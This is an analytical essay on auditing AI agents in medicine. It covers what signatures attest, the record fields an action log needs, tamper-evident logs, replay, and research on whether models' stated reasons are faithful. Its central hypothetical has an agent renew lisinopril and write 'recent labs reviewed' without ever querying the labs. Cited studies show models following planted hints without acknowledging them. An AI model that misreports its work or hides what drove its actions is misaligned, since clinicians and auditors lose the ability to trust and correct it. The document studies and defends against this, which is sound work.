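# Auditing the Reasoning of AI Agents in Medicine and Other Licensed Professions

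## What does a professional's signature do that an AI agent's output does not?

Physicians, lawyers, engineers and accountants sign many of the documents they produce, and the signature often carries legal force. A pharmacist in the United States cannot dispense a prescription drug until a licensed practitioner has ordered it. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme for older people and some younger people with disabilities, does not pay for nursing visits at home until a practitioner has certified that the patient qualifies. Such a signed statement is an attestation, in which a professional states that they did or reviewed something and takes responsibility for it.

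AI systems can now do some of the work that leads up to such a signature, and some can also take the final step. An AI agent can review a patient's chart, choose a drug and quantity, send the order to a pharmacy and write a note for the file. The note may read exactly like a physician's, but if the patient is harmed, a court or medical board could establish little from the note alone about who reviewed the case and what they looked at. Whether other records and rules could provide what is missing depends on what purpose the signature served.

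### Attestation in practice

The most routine attestation in medicine is the authentication of a chart entry. US federal hospital rules (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020) require the person responsible for providing or evaluating a service to authenticate the entry about it, with a date and time, even if someone else typed it. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, does not require scribes to sign. Its *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024) says that the treating practitioner signs, affirming that the note adequately documents the care. In July 2025, CMS clarified that a practitioner must also sign to authenticate records transcribed by AI or dictation software, according to LeadingAge's *CMS Clarifies Medicare Signature Requirements*.

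A prescription does more, because it authorises a pharmacist to dispense a drug. Under the U.S. Code's *Exemptions and consideration for certain drugs, devices, and biological products*, a pharmacist may dispense a prescription drug only on the written or oral prescription of a practitioner licensed to administer it, or as a refill that the prescriber authorised. For controlled substances, which are drugs such as opioids that carry a risk of abuse, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for signing a controlled substance prescription* requires an on-screen notice telling the practitioner that by completing the login "you are legally signing the prescription(s)". Most drugs need no such notice, but a prescriber who signs for an ordinary blood pressure pill authorises the pharmacy in much the same way.

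The certification of medical necessity is the most elaborate of these documents. *Physician Liability for Certifications in the Provision of Medical Equipment and Supplies* (1999), a fraud alert to physicians from the US health department's Office of Inspector General, explains that Medicare relies mainly on the treating physician's judgement to decide which services a patient needs, because that physician knows the patient's history. Congress has made payment for many services conditional on a signed certification. For care at home, under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Requirements for home health services*, the practitioner must certify that the patient is confined to the home, needs skilled care and is under a practitioner's care, with a plan in place. A clinician must also have met the patient, in person or by video, no more than 90 days before care starts or within 30 days after.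 The practitioner who establishes the plan signs and dates the certification, which must be renewed at least every 60 days if care continues. Medicare does not pay if the medical record does not support the certification.

CGS Medicare (2020), a contractor that handles Medicare claims, offers sample wording for this certification, written in the first person throughout: "The patient is under my care, and I have authorized services". The signer also promises to review the plan periodically, so the statement covers the future as well as the past.

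### Five functions of a signature

These documents differ, but a signature on any of them identifies a person, records their claim that they reviewed the case, shows that they accept responsibility, exposes them to penalties, and makes them available for questioning. These five functions are easy to mistake for one because a single signature performs them all.

The most basic function of a signature is to identify the signer. Medicare requires that a reviewer be able to tell who was responsible for a patient's care, including whoever ordered or certified a service. When a signature is illegible, a practice can submit a signature log, which only identifies the signer by matching the signature or initials to a printed name.

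By signing, a professional claims to have reviewed the case. In the Inspector General's account, prescriptions, orders and certificates "substantiate that the physician has reviewed the patient's condition". An earlier edition of the rules, the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), required anyone who signed the certificate for a broad group of services to have "knowledge of the case". A rubber stamp with a physician's name on it identifies the physician but doesn't show that they reviewed anything, because anyone in the office could have used it. CMS generally refuses stamps for this purpose, except from signers whose disability prevents them from signing. In those cases, it treats stamping as the signer's certification that they reviewed the document.

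A person can review a case without taking responsibility for it, as a colleague does when giving an opinion in the corridor. CMS defines a handwritten signature as a mark that signifies "knowledge, approval, acceptance, or obligation". Several people can hold responsibility at once. For controlled substances, the Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose of issue of prescription* places responsibility for proper prescribing on the practitioner and a corresponding responsibility on the pharmacist.

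Professionals can be penalised in several ways, with different thresholds. A patient can sue for malpractice if carelessness that falls below the professional standard causes harm. A state medical board can restrict or revoke a licence. Under the false-claims laws, which set a higher threshold, the federal government can pursue people who knowingly cause it to pay on false statements. The HHS Office of Inspector General has told physicians that someone who signs a false certification through mistake or simple negligence does not incur personal liability, while someone who knows it to be false, or signs with reckless disregard for the truth, risks criminal, civil and administrative penalties. CMS's model attestation has the signer explicitly acknowledge this risk. A signature makes it much harder to deny who made the decision, but the duty of care to the patient doesn't depend on it, and a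 physician who treats someone and forgets to sign can still be sued.

A signer can also be liable for what other people do. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a practitioner who does not report within one business day that the credential for signing controlled-substance prescriptions has been lost or compromised may be held responsible for any prescriptions someone writes with it. The rule was written with theft in mind, but it is a useful precedent for anyone thinking of giving a signing credential to software.

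The last function, availability for questioning, gets less attention than the others. When a Medicare contractor needs to settle a doubt about a missing signature or an entry's authenticity, it invites the billing practice to send a signed attestation or a signature log within 20 calendar days. Reviewers will consider an attestation only from the person who wrote the entry, not from a colleague in the same group, and nobody can use one to backdate a plan that needed a signature before treatment began. A court can go much further and ask that person under oath what they looked at and why they went ahead. They can answer from firsthand knowledge, though their answers may be self-serving or hazy.

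### What an AI agent is

For decades, hospitals have used software that advises clinicians. Older systems apply fixed rules to raise alerts, for example when two drugs interact, while later ones produce risk scores or read X-rays. An agent, by contrast, works through a task. *A comprehensive survey of AI agents in healthcare* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) counts a system as an agent if it has at least one of four properties: it runs in several steps, with earlier results shaping later ones; it calls on outside tools or databases as needed; it keeps track of the task from step to step; or it divides the work among several modules. A chatbot that only answers medical questions does not meet this definition.

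That test is broad, which suits a survey of a whole field. A narrower definition is more useful for questions of accountability, where the tools matter most. An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a records query or an order form. An action is any step that reads from or changes something outside the model, such as retrieving a chart or sending a prescription.

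Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support* (2026), give the example of an agent instructed to optimise a patient's blood-thinning treatment. It can retrieve the guidelines, assess the risk of bleeding, check for interactions with other drugs and recommend a monitoring schedule. All of this is still preparation or advice. Dinc and Ardic regard the line between recommending and executing as critical, and they want explicit human approval before any high-impact action. While an agent only recommends, a clinician still has to act on the recommendation and sign for it as usual, but once the agent executes the action itself, there may be no clinician's signature.

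How much of the signature's role remains depends on the system's level of autonomy, as a prescription renewal illustrates. An advisory system tells the physician that a renewal looks appropriate, and the physician writes the prescription. A supervised system acts while a human can intervene. For instance, it might prepare the renewal and send it only after a physician has had a chance to stop it. An autonomous system sends the renewal with no human review of that case, although somebody may check a sample of cases later. The level applies to each action rather than to the whole product, since one agent might retrieve charts autonomously but need approval for every order.

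Federal prescription law is written on the assumption that the prescriber is a licensed practitioner, which leaves the status of an autonomous AI prescriber unclear. A House bill, the U.S. Congress' *Healthy Technology Act of 2025* (2025), would let an AI system qualify as a practitioner if the state authorised it and the Food and Drug Administration cleared it. Utah has started a pilot of AI prescription renewals under state law.

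### The lisinopril renewal

Lisinopril, a common drug for high blood pressure, can raise blood potassium. Too much potassium can disturb heart rhythm, so prescribers check potassium levels from time to time. The normal range is about 3.5 to 5.0 mmol/L.

Suppose a patient taking lisinopril asks for a refill. An autonomous agent renews the drug for 90 days and writes "recent labs reviewed, no contraindication" in the chart. The agent never requested the lab results, which included a potassium level of 5.9 mmol/L from three weeks earlier. A physician who had seen that result would ordinarily have repeated the test and reconsidered the drug before renewing it.

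An investigator reviewing this case later might find three kinds of evidence. The surrounding software, not the model, keeps an action log of what the agent read, called, sent and received. Here it would show that the agent sent a prescription without requesting laboratory results. The reasoning trace is the text the model wrote while working towards the action, and it may or may not mention the laboratory results. A stated reason is any explanation the agent gives for an action, either in the trace or in a later note, such as the line in the chart.

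The log contradicts the line in the chart and, if the log is complete, shows that no review took place. It does not show why the agent went ahead without one. The investigator could detect this falsehood from the log only because it concerned something a log can capture. If the agent had retrieved the results and then written the same line, the log would show the retrieval, but the investigator still couldn't tell from it whether the potassium value influenced the renewal. Faithfulness is the degree to which a stated reason reflects what actually determined the action, and a log of requests and replies cannot establish it.

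Without human review, this renewal lacks all five functions of the signature, though some gaps are more serious than others. Identification is the easiest to replace. The log can record the software version, the deployer (the clinic that put the agent to use) and the developer (the company that built it). The chart may also name a clinician of record, the licensed person formally responsible for the decision, but that person never saw the case. The missing statement of review is more misleading because its usual wording still appears in the chart. The next physician will read "recent labs reviewed" as they would read it from a colleague, and may not check the labs themselves.

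Nobody accepted responsibility for this particular renewal either, although the clinic or the developer might have agreed in a contract to bear the consequences of renewals in general. The agent has no licence to lose and no money to pay a penalty. A patient could still try to sue the companies, but if a penalty depends on what the signer knew or recklessly ignored, it isn't obvious who would face it when nobody signed. An investigator can ask the model why it renewed the drug, but its fluent answer will be new text that needs checking just as much as the original note did.

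A physician could have written the same false line, and the Inspector General found physicians who had ordered equipment for patients they didn't know. But if a physician had written it, the patient's lawyer and the medical board would have had someone to question.

### Average performance and the single case

The agent may still be good at renewals. Suppose that it handles 10,000 of them and that expert reviewers agree with 99.5 per cent of its decisions. Physicians in a hurry might do worse. Most research so far has studied this kind of average performance, and Xu and colleagues found the field still concentrated on benchmarks and controlled evaluations. But the reviewers would have refused the other 50 renewals, and the agreement rate doesn't show which they were, why they happened or who answers for them. Whether a particular action can be explained and attributed is a separate question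 that a high average score doesn't answer.

One could reply that patients should care about the average rate of harm, and that if the agent harms fewer people than physicians do, insisting on an account of every action might delay something that saves lives. This is a serious argument for using the agent, but a much weaker one for doing without the account, partly because a clinic needs the account to find out whether a failure will recur. If the agent skipped the laboratory query because of a fault in its connection to the records system, other patients may have had the same kind of renewal that week, and the average won't identify them.

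The answers to the two questions can also differ in the other direction. If the potassium in the lisinopril case were 4.2, well within the normal range, the renewal would be correct, and a test that scored only outcomes would count it as a success. But the agent still would not have looked at the result, and the line in the chart would still be false.

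## What must a record of an agent's actions contain?

An investigator can catch the false line in the lisinopril chart only if somebody kept an action log that an outsider can follow without help from the clinic or the vendor. Many software logs don't meet that standard because engineers write them for colleagues who already know the system. Such a log might record that a call to the records system succeeded but not what the agent requested.

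### The fields

To reconstruct one action, an outsider needs the version of the model and of its instructions (the prompt), the information the agent retrieved, each tool call with its parameters, the output, any approval, the identity of whoever authorised the agent to act, and the time. The parameters are needed because "queried laboratory results" could mean last month's potassium or a cholesterol test from 2019. Approval and authorisation need separate entries because approval covers a single action, as when a physician clicks "approve" on one renewal. A medical director who signs a protocol letting the agent renew blood pressure drugs has authorised a class of actions, perhaps without ever seeing this patient's name.

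Published lists largely agree on this core. Sarangi and Datta (2026), in *Legal Frameworks for Governing Generalist and Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging*, call for recording all prompts, retrieved sources, tool calls and intermediate outputs. Xu, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Harness for Governable Medical AI Skill Ecosystems*, add the versions of any clinical rules and what the clinician did in response. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) draws on compliance guidance that also calls for recording the human authoriser and the result of any policy check. Under that guidance, software should write each record when the event happens rather than reconstruct it at the end of the task. If the agent crashes partway through, a record left until the end may never be written.

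*A global log for medical AI* (Noori, Boussina and colleagues, 2025) introduces MedLog, a protocol that creates a record every time a medical AI model runs. MedLog has already been used in a hospital setting. Each record has nine fields: a header with times and identifiers, the model version, the user, the target (usually a patient), the inputs, internal artifacts, the outputs, the outcomes and user feedback. The software sends a first message when the model starts, so a record exists even if the run fails, and later messages add to it. A shared identifier links the steps of a longer task. An agent's reasoning trace and its exchanges with other systems belong under internal artifacts. That field is optional, though an investigator examining an autonomous prescriber may need it most. MedLog also has no field specifically for approvals.

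Noori and colleagues ran MedLog at four sites. At one of them, an intensive care unit in Bern, it logged a model that warns of organ failure, and the records revealed a fault that nobody at the bedside could see. As the time since a patient's last laboratory test grew from under two hours to over 22, the model's average risk score fell from 0.18 to 0.01, even among patients who deteriorated within the next eight hours. The model had partly learned to associate a lack of recent tests with lower risk. This resembles the lisinopril failure, but the analysts found it by pooling many thousands of records, and none of the four systems was an agent that sent orders. The pilots are good evidence that hospitals can collect such records and learn from them, but they did not test whether an outsider could reconstruct a single prescription.

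### A log of the lisinopril renewal

Suppose the clinic's software kept the log below. Each entry also includes the model and prompt versions, the name of the medical director who signed the renewal protocol, and the words "approval: none required".

| No. | Time | Action and parameters | What came back |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 09:14:02 | Receive refill request: patient 4471, lisinopril 20 mg | Request from patient portal |
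| 2 | 09:14:04 | Read medication list: patient 4471 | Lisinopril 20 mg once daily |
| 3 | 09:14:06 | Read allergies: patient 4471 | None on file |
| 4 | 09:14:07 | Read blood pressure: patient 4471, past 12 months | Latest reading 128/82 |
| 5 | 09:14:15 | Send prescription: lisinopril 20 mg, 90 tablets | Pharmacy accepted |
| 6 | 09:14:16 | Write chart note: "recent labs reviewed, no contraindication" | Saved |

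The agent read from the chart only in entries 2 to 4, and it did not request laboratory results in any of them. The potassium of 5.9 mmol/L doesn't appear in the right-hand column either, so the agent did not receive it incidentally with other data. The investigator can therefore tell that the note in entry 6 is false without knowing how the model works.

The right-hand column is essential here. If entry 2 had read "Read chart summary: success", the summary might have included recent laboratory results, and the investigator could not tell. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, describe an action in that position as covered but not recoverable. They start from the verdict an auditor has to reach and work back to five properties the evidence must have:

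- **Action recoverability:** the record shows what the agent did, in enough detail to reconstruct it.
- **Lifecycle coverage:** it also shows the context, including retries, fallbacks and approvals.
- **Policy checkability:** it contains what is needed to decide whether the agent followed a given rule.
- **Responsibility attribution:** it traces the action back through every agent, tool and person involved.
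- **Evidence integrity:** nobody could have changed it unnoticed.

Policy checkability depends on which fields a log is designed to capture. In this framework, checking a rule can return "comply", "violate" or "undecidable". Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a field the log never captures, the answer stays "undecidable" however many events the log contains. For the rule "do not renew lisinopril without retrieving a potassium result from the past year", checking the sample log returns "violate", while checking the version with the chart summary returns "undecidable". A rule such as "give proper weight to an abnormal potassium" is outside the framework because no machine can check it against a list of events.

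A record should also show every action the agent attempted and how it ended. Suppose the agent had tried to query the laboratory system, the connection had timed out, and the agent had carried on. A log of only successful calls would look exactly like the table above. The chart note would be just as false, but the clinic would need to repair a different fault, and a court might divide the blame differently.

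Nian and colleagues turn the framework into an Auditability Card, a set of six questions for anyone who publishes or sells an agent. Five correspond to the properties above, and the last is about what happens when logs are missing. A hospital could reasonably ask a vendor all six before signing a contract.

Their measurements cover less than the framework does. A tool that intercepts every call before it runs, checks it and writes a signed record added a median of 8.3 milliseconds, while a typical model response takes one to 30 seconds, so delay is a weak reason not to log. A scan of six open-source agent projects found 617 security weaknesses, 269 of them critical, but these are only indirect evidence of poor auditability. They also tried to establish responsibility without logs, using hidden statistical marks in text that several agents had produced together. With all agent identifiers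 removed, the method attributed only 21 to 24 per cent of the material correctly, which was better than the alternatives but too low to be of much use in court. All three tools came from the same research group, which has not yet carried out a complete audit of a deployed system.

### Tamper evidence

A clinic facing a lawsuit has a motive to slip a line reading "Read laboratory results" into the log. The usual defence is a hash chain. A hash function, H, turns any text into a short string of fixed length. The same text always gives the same string, a change of one character gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two texts that share a string. The chain is defined by

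$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \parallel r_i)$$

where r_i is the i-th record, h_i is its hash, and the double bar means joining two pieces of text end to end.

For the sample log, the software joins an agreed starting value to entry 1 and hashes the result to get h_1. It joins h_1 to entry 2 and hashes that to get h_2, and so on up to h_6. It then signs each hash with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can check the signature. If somebody later inserts a laboratory query between entries 4 and 5, an auditor who recomputes the chain from the start will find a mismatch there, because the software computed h_5 directly from h_4 and entry 5. *aiAuthZ* (2026) includes a checker that recomputes the chain, reports the first break, and distinguishes a gap in the numbering from an altered entry.

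But the formula is public, so a person who controls the whole log can insert the line and then recompute every later hash. Signatures prevent this only if that person doesn't have the signing key, and a clinic that runs its own log may well have it. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that an append-only log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. The solution is to deposit the latest hash with an outsider at regular intervals. *Mandato* (2026) does this with sealed checkpoints that carry a trusted timestamp. Once an outsider holds h_6, an auditor can detect a rewritten log because it will end in a different value.

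The outside copy also helps detect deletions from the end of the log. In *A Safety-Bounded SDC-to-MCP Gateway for Medical AI Agents* (2026), a prototype's hash chain detected a change to its first record, but such a chain cannot reveal that records are missing from the end. If the clinic deleted entry 6, which contains the false note, the other five entries would still verify.

When an outsider holds a copy of the hash, the chain proves that nobody has altered the entries since the outsider received it. It doesn't prove that the entries were true or complete, because a false entry still gets a valid hash and an entry that the software never wrote leaves no gap in the chain.

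### Who keeps the log

*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into the log that an agent's own software kept about itself. A hash chain over that log flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the software flagged all 28. The sample is small, but one would expect this result because a hash chain can only protect what somebody puts into it.

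This weakness particularly affects the lisinopril case because the agent is accused of failing to do something. One authentic entry is enough to prove that the agent sent a prescription, but to prove that it never queried the laboratory results, the investigator has to be confident that the record would show such a query.

Entries can also disappear by accident. *Separation of Duties* tested a log that several processes wrote to at the same moment, and 9.66 per cent of records vanished with two writers and 31.32 per cent with eight, without any error message. These figures describe one design, and engineers can fix the fault. Still, if a clinic's log had this fault and had no entry for a laboratory query, the vendor could plausibly claim that the agent made the query and the entry was lost. Numbering each action before it runs would help, because a lost entry would then leave a gap in the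 sequence.

The best check is a record that somebody else keeps for their own purposes. The clinic's health records system, which holds the laboratory results, logs who opened what. If that log shows the agent's account opening the medication list, the allergies and the blood pressure readings at 09:14 but not the laboratory results, the vendor's explanation becomes very hard to believe. The pharmacy also keeps its own record of the prescription. Neither record can replace the action log, since Noori and colleagues point out that access logs don't capture how anyone used an AI model. The comparison is also less useful if one company supplies both the agent and the records system.

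An international meeting on AI safety, held in Singapore in May 2026, produced a consensus on how to divide this work. One of its ten principles for managing agents is auditability, which means that authorised parties must be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions, both while it runs and afterwards. The agent's developer should build logging that captures inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs and reasoning traces, including plans the agent rejected (whether those traces give its real reasons is a separate problem). The deployer should protect and monitor the log. Where several agents work together, whoever runs the coordinating layer should keep the audit trail coherent. The principle seems right, but it is only guidance, and it relies on the deployer to protect a log whose contents may harm the deployer more than anyone else.

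### Legal duties and retention

US law already requires something like the access log. The Security Rule of HIPAA, the federal health privacy law, requires hospitals, clinics and their contractors to record and examine activity in systems that contain electronic patient information. This covers an agent's reads and writes as well as a nurse's. But the rule doesn't specify which fields to record, and it is aimed mainly at improper access to patient data. A clinic could probably comply with a log that shows a software account opened a chart at 09:14 but omits the model version, the prompt and the data returned.

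The European Union's AI Act addresses AI more specifically, but it adds only a little detail about what records must contain. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, according to the summary in the European Commission's *Article 26*. Article 19, reproduced in DATUREX's *Art. 19 AI Act*, requires the same of providers, the Act's term for developers. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* objects that Article 12 requires recording but does not specify which records would settle a dispute or who should write them.

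None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as emergency triage, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. The later date would most likely apply to a renewal agent, if it counts as a medical device that needs outside assessment. A system already on the market by then is exempt unless its design changes significantly, but systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. Technical standards are also late. The latest update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) reports that only one of the harmonised standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

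Six months is short compared with the time patients have to sue. In Germany, the ordinary period is three years from the end of the year in which the patient learned of the harm and who caused it. A patient who is harmed in March 2029 and finds out at once could therefore sue until the end of 2032, but a deployer that kept its logs for only the required six months could have deleted them by October 2029. German doctors have to keep a patient's file for ten years, but it isn't obvious that an action log on a vendor's server belongs to the file.

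The Act requires a retention period that suits the system's purpose and lasts at least six months. Other laws that require a longer period take precedence. One could argue that a suitable period for a prescribing agent lasts at least until the patient can no longer sue. This reading is sensible, but a clinic would be unwise to wait for a court to confirm it before keeping records that long.

In the US, the time limit for malpractice suits varies by state. New York generally gives plaintiffs two and a half years. Utah gives them two years from when they discovered the injury or should have discovered it, but no more than four years after the event. HIPAA requires organisations to keep certain compliance documents for six years, longer than either period, but that rule does not clearly cover raw log entries. One of MedLog's options is to keep summaries for a long time and detailed records for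 less. This makes sense for monitoring a model's performance, but it would discard the detailed records first, and those matter more in a lawsuit.

### Why running the case again may not work

A log with little detail may not be enough, because an investigator may not be able to reproduce the agent's actions by giving it the same request again. Exact replay can fail for several reasons, some of which get worse with time.

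Language models usually choose each next word at random from a weighted list. A developer can set the randomness, called temperature, to zero, but *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that output from models on shared servers still varies, because tiny rounding differences depend on how the server groups requests. However, *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (2026) cites work in which more than 98 per cent of word fragments matched when the sampling settings were fixed, and another system that reproduced its output exactly on fixed hardware. Close replay is therefore possible for someone who controls the machine, but an outside investigator rarely does. Even a 2 per cent difference can matter if it falls where the agent decides which tool to call.

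In the San Diego pilot of MedLog, a language model answered each question about a patient's chart several times for a sepsis quality report. Its answers all agreed for 83.6 per cent of the patient-question pairs and varied for the rest, about one in six.

An agent's actions can have different effects each time they are repeated, because its environment can vary. In *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, Liu and Lu (2026) took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and replayed the code the agents had written, which removed the model's own randomness. With the declared settings restored, 42 runs reproduced. When they also reset the random-number generator before each step, 68 did. In one pair of replays, the same call got matching responses but changed the database in different ways, so a log of only calls and responses would have missed the difference.

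Those experiments were run under good conditions, soon after the event. A lawsuit may come years later, when the vendor may have retired the model or updated it without changing its name. The original version may then be impossible to run unless somebody had a duty to keep a copy of each version, which a licence could impose.

The patient's records will have changed too. Perhaps the laboratory later reported that the blood sample had been damaged, which can falsely raise a potassium reading, and corrected 5.9 to 4.6. An agent rerun on the corrected chart would face a different case. *Generated Context versus Governed State* (Pissarra and Souza, 2026) proposes storing four timestamps with every fact: when it happened, when someone documented it, when the system received it, and when the system first took it into account. Corrections would be new entries linked to the old ones, which would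 stay unchanged. An investigator could then check what the agent could have known at 09:14 on the day, which a court would want to know. Both authors work for a company that sells such infrastructure, and they report no results.

*The Log is the Agent* (2026) avoids most of these difficulties by recording every response from the model and the tools and reusing those responses during replay, so the run comes out the same every time. This kind of replay shows what happened, but it can't show whether the agent would have refused the renewal had it seen the potassium result. It also works only if the log is complete.

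### Privacy and cost

Keeping everything in the record means copying large parts of patients' charts to a second place, where more people may see them and they could also be stolen. MedLog can reduce this copying by storing a reference to a laboratory result instead of the result itself. But the reference retrieves the chart's current value, so if the result has since been corrected, an auditor may see 4.6 where the agent saw 5.9.

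Storing a hash of the original value alongside the reference would reveal the change. *Mandato* uses hashes this way so that a party can keep a sensitive value out of the log, disclose it later, and prove it genuine. But medical data can have few plausible values, perhaps a hundred for a potassium result, so anyone with a bare hash could try them all. The software therefore has to mix in a secret random number before hashing.

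*aiAuthZ* offers another compromise: it encrypts the contents of each entry and erases them after a set period, but keeps the entry itself and its place in the chain. After erasure, an auditor could still prove that the agent made three queries and sent a prescription. That might be enough in the lisinopril case, provided the surviving part of each entry names the kind of data the agent requested. It would not be enough if the agent had retrieved the potassium result and the dispute was about its value. Nian and colleagues concede that they haven't established which of these privacy measures preserve enough detail for an audit.

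Storage is expensive at scale. The New York pilot of MedLog, which logged a model that predicts missed appointments, produced 2.9 million records in eight months, and an agent's records would be much bulkier than a single risk score. Noori and colleagues suggest detailed tracing for new systems and after major updates, then tracing either a sample of cases or only the risky ones. A sample is enough to estimate an agent's average performance, but it will probably miss the patient who was harmed. Tracing only risky cases does little better, because a renewal for a patient with no known problem looks routine when the agent hasn't seen the potassium result.

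A clinic that wants to store less should start with the model's long working text, which it could sample or delete early. The record of each action, with its parameters and result, is much shorter. The clinic could keep those entries encrypted for as long as the patient can sue, and open them only for an audit or a complaint. Someone other than the clinic should also hold a copy of the key, because otherwise the clinic could destroy the evidence by losing its own copy.

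## Do an agent's stated reasons show why it acted?

An action log can prove that the agent in the lisinopril case never requested the laboratory results. Suppose instead that it requested them, received the potassium of 5.9 mmol/L and renewed the drug anyway. Suppose also that its reasoning trace reads "blood pressure well controlled at 128/82, continue current dose". That statement is true, and the log confirms that the agent read the blood pressure. But the log also lists a prompt from the clinic that discouraged unnecessary refusals and a message from the patient about how hard it was to get time off work for appointments. The blood pressure, the prompt or the message could have led the agent to renew the drug, and the log can't show which one did.

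A stated reason is faithful if it matches what actually determined the action, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing. The two are easy to confuse. "Renewed because the prompt discouraged refusals" might be perfectly faithful, but no physician would accept it. The line about blood pressure would satisfy many reviewers even if it had no influence on the renewal. A physician can judge plausibility by reading the note, but judging faithfulness usually takes an experiment.

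*Agentic AI Enhances Physician Trust in Clinical Decision Making* (2026) studies how plausible physicians find an agent's reasoning. Physicians read the agent's traces, which displayed its tool use and the guidelines it had retrieved, and judged them trustworthy in about 84 per cent of cases. A displayed guideline is better than a bare assertion because a physician can look it up, but it may not have determined what the agent did.

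### Hint experiments

The usual way to measure faithfulness is to plant a cause and see whether the model mentions it. A researcher asks a model a multiple-choice question and records the answer, then asks again with a hint that points to a wrong option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours B. If the answer switches to B, the hint probably caused the switch, and the researcher checks whether the trace acknowledges it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, expresses the result as

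$$\text{faithfulness rate} = \frac{\text{influenced answers whose trace acknowledges the hint}}{\text{all influenced answers}}$$

where an influenced answer is one that differs from the original and matches the hint. If a hint changes 200 answers and the traces acknowledge it in 50 of them, the rate is 25 per cent. The attraction of the method is that the researcher knows one real cause of the answer without having to look inside the model.

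Turpin and colleagues (2023) established this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. In one version, they rearranged the worked examples in the prompt so that the correct answer was always (A). In another, the prompt suggested an answer, and when the suggestion was wrong, accuracy on 13 reasoning tasks fell by as much as 36 percentage points. The models followed these cues but did not mention them in their explanations. Those models wrote explanations only because the prompt asked for them, so Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the exercise in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) with models trained to reason at length before answering. When a cue had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the cue 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent.

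More recent models do better on average, though not uniformly. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose trained parameters are publicly available, on 498 questions with six kinds of hint. The models acknowledged the hint in 69.7 per cent of the 10,276 answers it influenced. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent, and model size explained almost none of the variation. These results are not clear evidence of progress. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, nearly double its score in Anthropic's study, but Young attributes the difference partly to more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgement. When a different automated judge assessed the same answers, the overall rate was 82.6 per cent. A vendor's faithfulness score therefore means little unless the vendor also discloses the hints and the judge.

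Models acknowledged a leaked answer key in their traces 79.4 per cent of the time, a professor's opinion 53.9 per cent, and a claim that they had given the same answer before 35.5 per cent. This is a concern for medicine, where illicit answer keys are rare but earlier decisions are common. An agent might approve a routine refill, for example, because the prescription was "renewed without problems last time".

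Young also compared the traces with the final answers users see. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5 per cent of traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6 per cent of answers did. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned it in 93 per cent of its traces and in none of its answers. An agent's chart note resembles the answer more than the trace, since the model writes it for others to read. A clinic that deletes traces early to save storage but keeps the chart notes would therefore lose the more informative record.

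### Influences that arrive through tools

In these experiments the hint was part of the question, whereas an agent gets most of its information by calling tools. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models, including DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6, information about a user's preferences, such as politics or level of expertise. The same words appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's output. They checked whether the answer followed the preference and whether the trace recorded a decision to tailor the answer, which is a stricter requirement than mentioning the preference.

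For all 15 models, traces recorded the decision less often when the information came from a tool. The difference ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. Traces also revealed less when the model had to infer the preference from raw material, such as emails or browsing history, than when it received a summary. Both conditions apply to a patient's chart, which is mostly raw material that an agent reads through tools.

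A low disclosure rate matters less if the model rarely follows the cue, so Gema and colleagues combine the two quantities:

$$U = F \times (1 - V)$$

F is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference, and V is the share of those cases in which the trace records the decision to follow it. U is the share of all cases in which the answer follows the preference but the trace doesn't record the decision. If half the answers follow the preference and 40 per cent of their traces record the decision, U is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30 per cent. On every model, U was higher for tool results, by 3 to 21 percentage points.

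When instructed to attribute each piece of information to its source and explain how it shaped the answer, seven models showed a smaller gap and four showed a larger one. For some of the seven, the gap shrank mainly because unrecorded influence from the user's message increased. Telling the models that a monitoring system would review their reasoning made little difference, so a clinic probably can't fix the problem by adding an instruction to the prompt. The questions were about preferences rather than clinical matters, and the researchers wrote the tool calls, so the models only continued from the results. I expect the direction of the effect to carry over to clinical agents more reliably than its size.

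### Medical questions and clinical agents

Studies of medical questions mostly agree with the general findings. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (*Faithful or Just Plausible?*, 2026) gave 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam to ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all leading models in 2025. When they added a one-line hint naming a wrong option, the models chose that option in 74 to 85 per cent of cases, and accuracy fell by 65 to 74 percentage points. Claude's explanations acknowledged the hint about half the time, while those of ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. These explanations were part of the models' replies, and the models' reasoning traces may have acknowledged the hint more often, as traces did in Young's comparison.

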